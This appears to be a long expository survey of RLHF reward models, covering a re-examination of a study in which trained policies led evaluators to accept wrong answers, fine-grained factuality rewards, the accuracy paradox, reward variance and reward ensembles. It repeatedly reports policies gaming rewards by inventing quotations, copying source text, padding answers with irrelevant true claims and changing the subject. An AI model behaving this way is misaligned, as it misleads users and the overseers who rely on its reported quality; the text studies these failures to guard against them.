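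A fall of 1.8 points on 250 questions could easily be noise, so the original run and the ablation also differ less than they seem to. The ablation does not meet Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which is a rise in the proxy reward with a fall in accuracy. But a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still learning something other than how to answer correctly.

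The ablation also doesn't isolate the reward model. It removed text from both the policy and the reward model, and a policy without the evidence will answer badly under any reward. The most informative missing run would give the policy the full story and the reward model none of it. Each run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and the researchers say their computing budget ruled out further ablations.

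The new prompts describe a system that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. If that check was running in the ablation, the reward model still had some evidence about the story even without the text, and this could have discouraged invented quotations.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the general-reward setting and did not repeat any human study. No one has therefore independently tested the increase in approval of wrong answers or any result from the task-specific experiment. They also found truncated prompts in the second half of the original paper, which is about computer programs, but did not retrain those policies.

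### The original authors' reply

The forum version of the re-examination includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular reinforcement-learning software, including the TRLX library they used, commonly truncates its inputs. The largest laboratories may be able to afford training on long contexts, but many other companies can't. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to give it the same weakness as real judges with limited time, who can't check a long source for every answer.

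They reject the suggestion that this amounts to training a model to deceive. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it to deceive or design the reward to encourage deception, and the policy's arguments misled people whose judgements played no part in its training. In their view, a flaw can be more or less intentional.

Truncation is a common software default, and it adds some noise to training when it shortens a few long inputs. Here it cuts nearly every story to a tenth of its length, which makes most of the questions unanswerable. That would be a bug in any system meant to answer questions about stories.

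The argument about human judges is better, because people do label long text without checking all of it. Yet the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage and could look up a suspicious quotation within three minutes. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did not have the full story, but as Chandna and colleagues note, many of them read arguments for both sides and a tool showed them which quotations were genuine. The reward models had neither the story nor these aids, so they were in a worse position to judge than the people they were supposed to imitate.

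The human results still hold for the policies that Wen and colleagues trained, which did persuade careful readers to accept more wrong answers. The dispute is over how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a policy. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and question only what this experiment shows about the size of that incentive.

### What a score without evidence can measure

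The effect of the missing story on the reward model doesn't depend on how the dispute ends. Let q be the question with its options, y the response and s the story. A reward model trained to predict correctness from q and y alone can at best learn

r(q, y) = P(correct given q, y) = Σ P(s given q, y) × C(s, q, y)

where the sum runs over all the stories that could lie behind the question, and C is 1 if the answer is right for that story and 0 if it is wrong. The score is an average over stories, so it can't change with the actual one.

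Suppose a question asks why a captain turned back, and the response says he was out of fuel and quotes the line "the gauge had read zero since dawn". The answer may be right if the line is in the story and wrong if the policy made it up. The reward model receives the same words in both cases, so it must give them the same score. A larger reward model or more training data can't fix this, because the story still isn't in the input.

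A reward model that never saw the story can still be fairly accurate on its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers supported by a specific quotation were right 70% of the time and other answers 50% of the time. The reward model would correctly learn to prefer answers with quotations. PPO would then teach the policy to add a quotation to every answer. The predicted chance of being right would rise from 50% to 70% while accuracy stayed at 50%, because quotations were correlated with right answers only as long as the writers took them from the story.

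Training the reward model for the task doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. The task-specific model learned from judgements of the same kind of argument that the policy was writing, so it could learn in detail which arguments people find convincing. The evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points with that reward model, compared with 7.4 for the general one. This shows that a reward model can match the task closely and still be a bad guide to correctness, but it doesn't prove that task-specific training caused the extra error, because the two models also differed in the amount and type of training data.

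Pairwise accuracy on held-out judgements would not reliably expose this fault, because the held-out arguments come from the same writers as the training arguments and have the same correlation between sounding right and being right. A more direct check is whether a careful person could tell a true response from a false one from the reward model's exact input alone, after any truncation. For the QuALITY reward models, a careful person usually could not. Factuality rewards that take the source passages as input pass this check if the passages contain the relevant facts and fit within the input limit.

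## Long-form question answering with rewards trained for the task

The QuALITY reward models scored arguments about stories without being given the stories, but Wu and colleagues gave their factuality reward model the source passages. They trained it on human judgements of individual sentences, used it in PPO alongside separate reward models for relevance and completeness, and compared the result with PPO on a single overall score. The answers were only a few sentences long, so people could check every statement against the passages.

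### QA-Feedback

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of questions that have more than one correct answer. One question is when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. France began secretly shipping supplies in 1775 and signed a treaty of alliance in 1778, so a good answer gives both dates and explains the difference. Wu and colleagues supplied each question with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant facts. Their version, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 training questions, 500 for validation and 948 for testing.

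They first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by present standards, on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then answered the remaining training questions and the validation questions. Fifteen crowd workers highlighted text in these answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then highlighted false or unverifiable statements in the rest, and noted any missing information. The same workers also compared pairs of answers for overall quality, as in ordinary RLHF. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

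Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of label, using Longformer, a network designed for long inputs.

| Reward model | Unit it scores | Reads the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | No | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | Yes | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Yes | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | Yes | 57.2% |

The first two accuracies are for classifying a piece of text as faulty or not, and the last two are for picking the better of two answers. About 68% of the sentences in the factuality training data had no error, so a model that never reported an error would be right about 68% of the time. The factuality model's 77.8% is only about 10 points higher. For relevance, a model that never reported an error would be right only about 52% of the time.

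The overall preference model is only slightly more accurate than chance, even with about 15,000 labelled pairs. Two workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on which of two answers was better overall, and they take this as support for asking people about one kind of error at a time.

### Where the rewards go

Wu and colleagues assign each reward to the last token of the text it applies to, rather than assigning the whole score to the answer's last token. The relevance reward is +0.3 for a good sub-sentence and −0.3 for a bad one, and the factuality reward is +0.5 or −0.5 for each sentence. The completeness model's score is multiplied by 0.3 and assigned at the end of the answer. A KL penalty still applies to every token.

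Suppose someone asks when a town's lighthouse opened. According to the passages, a French engineer designed the old lighthouse, which has a white tower and opened in 1874, and a second lighthouse opened in 1902. The policy answers, "The lighthouse opened in 1874, and its tower is white. A local architect designed it."

| Text just completed | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
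| The lighthouse opened in 1874, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| and its tower is white. | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| A local architect designed it. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The penalty for the false claim falls at the end of that claim, which makes it easier for the value model to link the penalty to the text that caused it. An omission has no specific location in the text, so the penalty for leaving out the second lighthouse still falls on the last token of the answer.

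### Compared with one overall score

The table below gives results on the test questions. The first column of figures shows the percentage of sub-sentences in which the relevance model detected no error, the second shows the percentage of sentences in which the factuality model detected no error, and the third shows the completeness model's average score.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
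|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| The same, then PPO on overall preference | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| The same, then PPO on three rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

These scores favour the last policy because they come from the reward models used to train it, so the human evaluation is better evidence. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers than in those of the policy trained on overall preference. They judged its answers more complete on 19.5% of questions, less complete on 9.5%, and equally complete on the rest. The answers of the policy trained on overall preference were even more irrelevant and repetitive than those of the model before PPO.

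The gap in overall quality was smaller. Workers preferred the policy trained with three rewards for 61 questions (30.5%) and the policy trained with the overall preference model for 49 (24.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Still, the second policy showed no advantage on the judgement it was trained for.

The comparison changes several things at once. The three reward models had different labels, were more accurate and delivered their rewards earlier, and any of these could have helped. A second experiment isolates the timing. Wu and colleagues used PPO to make GPT-2 less toxic, with an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. One version scored the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score:

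(s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ) = s₀ − sₙ

where sᵢ is the toxicity of the text after i sentences. The intermediate scores cancel, so both versions pay the same total apart from a constant. Yet the average worst-case toxicity, 0.192 before training, fell to 0.081 with sentence rewards and only to 0.130 with the single reward, and the text was also more fluent. Earlier rewards therefore helped even when the reward model was the same. The texts had at most 48 tokens, and the advantage might be larger in long answers, where a final score has more tokens to account for.

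### Trading one quality for another

Wu and colleagues then varied the weight on relevance, and in other runs they removed one reward model. The first three rows below are for test questions, and the rest are for validation questions.

| Rewards | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
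| Relevance weight 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| All three (relevance 0.3) | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, stopped using the passages, and made more false statements than before PPO. In both cases, one score reached its highest value in the table while the answers got worse.

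The reward's arithmetic helps explain the changes in length. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas gets 0.5 for factuality minus the relevance weight, so its net reward is 0.1 when that weight is 0.4, 0.2 when it is 0.3, 0.3 when it is 0.2, and 0.5 when there is no relevance reward. Answer length increased in the same order. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty and any rescaling of rewards during training, but it shows that adding up rewards sentence by sentence can encourage a policy to keep writing. The relevance weight limits this only if it is large enough relative to the reward for true statements.

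Copying from the source can also help a policy avoid the factuality model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues read 20 sentences that the model had misjudged, and many were paraphrases rather than text copied from a passage. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copying as a form of reward hacking in its own right, because automatic checks of faithfulness tend to favour copied text. It cites earlier research on search engines that write answers, in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that readers found less useful.

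### Rewarding factuality alone

QA-Feedback provides passages for every question, but a general assistant has to answer without them, and its answers may contain dozens of facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this setting in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, using an automatic checker called VeriScore. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, its factual precision is F/T.

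Precision is easy to game, because an answer with one safe claim can score as well as one with fifty correct claims. The policy can also score well by changing the subject. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The response scored well because VeriScore checks whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question.

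Chen and colleagues therefore built a reward with three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if the answer beats the starting model's, otherwise 0]

The first term is precision with a small adjustment, and the second rewards more supported claims. The third is meant to maintain relevance and general quality: the starting model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. A response in the wrong format gets −1. A faster version of VeriScore takes less than five seconds per answer, down from about two minutes, which made it practical to check every answer during training.

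Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. This table averages results across six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rates compare each policy with the original Llama model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
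| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy in the third row has the best VeriScore by a clear margin but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had filled its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points over precision alone and lowered precision by less than 2 points. Their main model uses precision and relevance without the detail term. DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

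The effect of the detail term is harder to interpret. With λ at 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds only about 0.007 to the reward. So small an incentive is unlikely to have caused the whole change between the second and third rows, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

Chen and colleagues list shorter answers as the first danger of rewarding precision, but the answers in their table did not get shorter. This may be partly because of how they adjust precision, which gives an answer with one true claim and no others a score of 1/2, and an answer with ten a score of 10/11. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) does report shortening, with a stricter reward for answers in which every sentence has support. One model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, since fewer sentences meant fewer chances of an unsupported one. The paper proposes a rubric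 for each question that also rewards the answer for including what it should.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different safeguards, combining its factuality reward with a preference model's score, a format check and a length penalty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a VeriScore reward with added detail and relevance terms as one of its baselines.

It is still unclear how well these terms prevent padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran several methods and counted filler claims, which are supported but irrelevant. It found filler in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that writes them. One of these methods, FactGRPO, gave higher rewards to biographies with more filler claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

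Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, and they cite an estimate that verifying a long answer by hand costs $4. They used different language models for the checking in training and in the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the policy learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers follow the VeriScore procedure, so a type of claim that the procedure handles badly would inflate the policy's score in both training and evaluation. The scores can also miss whether a true claim is informative. In a sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained policy left out the founder and visitor numbers that the original model had invented, but it also said that the hospital can handle emergencies and serves the community's health needs, which is true of most hospitals.

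### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models can produce worse policies on QA-Feedback, the opposite of what we would expect if a flawed reward causes these faults. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, a different team from those behind ODIN and the factuality reward, trained Longformer reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saving them at many points from almost untrained to fully trained. They then ran PPO with the saved models on three sizes of T5.

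| Quality | Accuracy of saved reward models | Accuracy of the judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For each quality, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models give more suitable feedback and make training more stable, while very accurate ones can lead to overfitting. They did not test overfitting directly, and they measured the reward models' accuracy on test sets, where an overfitted reward model would do worse.

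The judging models are a weak point because they share an architecture and training data with the models under test, and their accuracies match those of Wu and colleagues' reward models exactly. A judge that misclassifies more than a fifth of sentences can't reliably separate good policies from policies that exploit its mistakes. With the smallest T5, the plotted factuality scores come close to 1.0, whereas Wu and colleagues' much larger policy reached 0.82. The small policy may have become almost perfectly factual, but more plausibly it learned to produce a kind of sentence that the judge nearly always accepts, such as text copied from a passage.

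Judging one quality at a time adds to the problem, because the policy that scores best on a single quality may be the most lopsided, as in Wu and colleagues' runs with one reward removed.

Judge error is a less likely explanation for the paradox itself. The most accurate reward model in each series was nearly as accurate as the judge and had probably learned much the same rules. A policy trained on it should have done especially well with that judge, but it did worse than policies trained on less accurate models.

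Selection could explain at least part of this. Chen and colleagues measured performance at intervals across a grid of reward models and picked out the best runs. Suppose the grid had ten reward models for each quality, all equally useful for training. The most accurate one would then have a 90% chance of not producing the best result. Across three qualities and three policy sizes, the chance of this happening in all nine comparisons would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. The number ten is invented, but the calculation shows that the pattern could arise even if accuracy made no difference. Chen and colleagues' published settings list a single random seed, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged their results over three runs.

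Training also stopped whenever the KL divergence exceeded 20. The runs Chen and colleagues plot stayed below that level, so the limit probably didn't determine the outcome of those comparisons. But it kept the experiment away from heavy optimisation, where an inaccurate reward model should do the most harm.

A factuality reward model with "moderate accuracy" might simply be lenient. One that never reports an error would already be near the bottom of the accuracy range for factuality. The best-performing factuality reward model did give higher rewards on average than the most accurate one.

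The results suggest that differences of a few points in reward-model accuracy did not determine how good the policy was, much as the benchmark scores of off-the-shelf reward models were weak predictors of how well they worked in PPO. The findings don't establish that a developer should prefer a less accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

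### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a firmer reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are, but the speed of training depends on how widely they vary across the responses the policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt.

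Suppose a policy writes one of four responses to a question, each with 25% probability, and two reward models score the responses as follows.

| Response | True quality | Accurate model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.515 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.505 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.495 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.485 | 0.1 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly. The rough model puts C above B, so it gets five of the six right. Both give an average score of 0.5, but the rough model's reward variance is 0.1, which is 800 times the accurate model's 0.000125.

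In the simplest kind of policy, each response has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

For response A, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 under the accurate model and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 under the rough one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, A's probability is 25.1% with the accurate model and 27.5% with the rough one. The rough model also wrongly makes C more likely and B less likely. Even so, it raises average true quality from 0.5 to 0.5125, while the accurate model raises it only to 0.5006, a gain one-twentieth as large despite the better ranking.

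Given enough steps and no KL penalty, both reward models would lead the policy to write A every time. If the rough model instead scored C at 0.9 and A at 0.7, the first step would still raise true quality, to about 0.507, because D would become less likely. But training would eventually make the policy write C every time, and quality would end at 0.4, below where it started. A wide spread of scores speeds up the early gains, but the final quality depends on how the reward model ranks the answers, especially at the top.

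Razin and colleagues prove that training can't speed up quickly after the slow start. When the reward variance is small, the slope of the training objective is small, and so are the higher derivatives that determine how fast the slope can grow. The time needed for a given rise in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so an 800-fold drop in variance makes this minimum about nine times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the score.

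They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. If the inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above everything else, training finds that response, and the order of the rest hardly matters. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, since a reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

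The last two proofs assume the simple kind of policy in the example, and all three assume exact gradients and very small steps. The rough model's advantage in the example also depends on the algorithm. GRPO would remove it by rescaling the scores within each group. The accurate model would then raise true quality about 1.4 times as fast as the rough one, if its tiny gaps contained no error. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

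To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the simulated rater. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together. They then used RLOO to train a 2.8B Pythia policy on each of these six rewards and on ArmoRM itself. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

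| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, although ArmoRM's score defined true quality. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Training with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given quality with a smaller KL divergence.

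After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in true quality at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated with it at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They point out that the relationship between accuracy and improvement can differ in other sets of reward models.

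Reward variance alone does not predict which reward model will work best either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise to match. The best-performing reward model varied by policy.

According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, responses with mediocre scores can also slow training by holding up progress towards better ones. The paper found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with improvement for policies trained on other prompts, and it recommends testing reward models on prompts close to those used in training.

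Reward variance can't resolve the accuracy paradox. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, the best-performing reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, as the theory would suggest, but less variable rewards on factuality. These figures also appear to measure variation over the course of training, not among responses to the same question.

The theory matters for factuality rewards on long answers because a precision reward separates answers less as they get longer. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 68% chance of being right, independently of the others. Precision then has a standard deviation of 0.21 across answers with 5 claims, but only 0.07 across answers with 40, because lucky and unlucky claims average out. A relevance term that adds 0.1 to the reward for half of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.05, so with 40-claim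 answers it influences training almost as much as precision does. This may be why such a small weight was enough to change what the policy in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* wrote.

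## Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give ordinary text similar scores but make different mistakes on unusual text. If a response exploits one model's mistake, the others may still score it low, so a developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. The models in such a reward ensemble all estimate the same quality, whereas Wu and colleagues used separate models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

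### Three rules

Let r₁ to r_k be the scores that k reward models give one response, and let μ be their average. The usual ways to combine them are:

Mean: R = μ

Minimum: R = the lowest of r₁ … r_k

Variance penalty: R = μ − w × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²

The weight w determines how much disagreement lowers a response's score. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with five reward models and w = 0.5.

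| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.20 | −0.1 | 1.94 | 0.23 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.00 |

Two reward models score B at about 3, and the other three score it near 0. The mean ranks B above A, so it would push the policy towards B even if the two high scores are wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty rank A above B, but if B is excellent and the three low scores are wrong, they steer the policy away from a good response.

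Response C is long and repetitive. Suppose its true quality is only 0.5, but all five reward models learned from the same labels to score longer answers higher. They agree about C as closely as they agree about A, so neither cautious rule lowers C's score by much, and all three rules pick C.

The cautious rules also need the reward models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one reward model scored every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others did, the mean would still rank the responses in the same order. The minimum would leave out that reward model, and the variance would mostly measure the offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

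The right weight for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by 10 makes the means 10 times smaller but the variances 100 times smaller. With w still at 0.5, B would then beat A by 0.11 to 0.10.

### Tests with a simulated rater

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested all three rules in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. The simulated rater was a 7B reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. A 1.4B Pythia model wrote two answers of at most 256 tokens to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the rater's scores determined which was better. Coste and colleagues also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

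Each ensemble had five reward models, which in most tests had 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the scoring layer.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles raised the rater's final score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the score eventually fell as n grew when the ensemble used the mean rule, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

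PPO was a harder test for the two cautious rules. Without a KL penalty, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the over-optimisation without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's quality.

Percentage gains in a reward score depend on the score's zero point, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the rater preferred the ensemble's answer to a single reward model's, after training on noisy labels.

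| Rule | Best-of-n, 44M | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.8 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Minimum | 58.3 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Variance penalty (w = 0.5) | 58.2 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

The PPO figures vary by about 3 points depending on which single reward model serves as the opponent, so it is hard to tell whether the minimum or the variance penalty does better. The mean is clearly worse than both with the 7M and 1.3B reward models. Disagreement among the reward models helps explain why. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule, as the policy moved towards responses like B, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with w = 0.1.

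Measuring each reward model's loss on held-out comparisons beforehand would not have identified the robust ones. Coste and colleagues found that the 44M model with the highest loss resisted over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did not. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust.

In the published samples, the ensembles reduced repetition but did not eliminate factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating "It is a major hub". Policies trained with the cautious rules repeated themselves much less, but one put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and another put it about 70 miles east of the city. At least one of these answers is wrong, but both scored well enough that training did not remove them.

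The simulation also favours ensembles, because randomly reversed labels have no pattern that all five reward models could learn. Real labellers make systematic errors, such as choosing the longer answer when they are unsure, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same preference.

### Tests with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion:

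- Summaries of Reddit posts, up to 128 tokens, with reward models trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons.
- Replies from a chat assistant, up to 256 tokens, with reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data.
- Summaries of news articles, up to 64 tokens, with reward models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. This reward covers factual consistency and nothing else.

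Researchers pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble consists of five reward models built on the same pretrained model. A pretraining ensemble uses five reward models built on different pretrained models, which makes it more varied, but it takes much more compute to create.

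The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 Reddit summaries was best. Two 3B reward models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time. Agreement fell further on the output of policies trained with PPO, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

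The next table shows the quality of chat replies after PPO with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. Quality was measured with a larger T5 reward model. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

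As the penalty weakened, quality collapsed with the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble did far better, but its quality also fell in the last row. With 3B reward models, both ensembles were still improving at a coefficient of 0.01, and their scores were close (2.65 and 2.56, compared with 2.25 for a single reward model).

These results suggest, as a rough comparison, that neither several reward models nor one larger model is consistently better for a similar total number of parameters. On chat replies, a single 770M reward model reached a best score of 1.83, slightly above the 1.75 of the pretraining ensemble of five 220M models. On Reddit summaries, five 770M models with different pretraining reached 2.04, while a single 3B model reached 1.73.

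The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the reward models under test, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated with PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that had not been trained on those preferences. Ensembles still did better than single reward models in PaLM 2's judgements, but those judgements showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's scores.

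The choice of rule mattered less than in the simulated tests. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, and the mean was usually the best or close to it in best-of-n. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. That may explain why Coste and colleagues got different results. Their reward models were mostly tiny and trained on very noisy labels, so individual models made large errors, which the cautious rules are good at catching.

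All the reward models shared several faults, and PPO exploited them whether it used one model or five. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After PPO, around 50% of replies were lists for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest passage copied from the post, although preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On the news task, where a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source, all the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The ensembles helped little on this task, and the difference in pretraining hardly mattered.

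Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how far the responses are from the training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they can all extend the same pattern in the same direction, so their agreement there is poor evidence that they are right.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models keeps five networks in memory and runs all of them on every response, so its cost rises in proportion to its size. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the networks themselves. They fine-tune M reward models from one pretrained model, varying settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data, and then average each weight:

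φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The result is one reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This saves compute only during scoring, because the developer still has to do M fine-tuning runs.

Weight averaging works because fine-tuning leaves the networks' weights close enough together that averaging them also gives a good reward model. This isn't true of networks trained from scratch, so weight averaging can't merge reward models with different pretraining seeds, the kind that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

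Ramé and colleagues also argue that weight averaging filters out errors specific to one run. In a simplified two-layer model with a very large number of members, if each run learns a feature of the text with probability p, an ordinary ensemble weights that feature in proportion to p, and weight averaging weights it in proportion to p². In the ordinary ensemble, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 4.5 times as much as one that 20% learn. After weight averaging, it counts about 20 times as much. A preference for longer text that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full weight under both methods.

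An experiment with 25% of the training labels reversed supports the argument. The averaged reward model fitted the reversed labels less closely than an ordinary ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on summaries from policies outside its training data.

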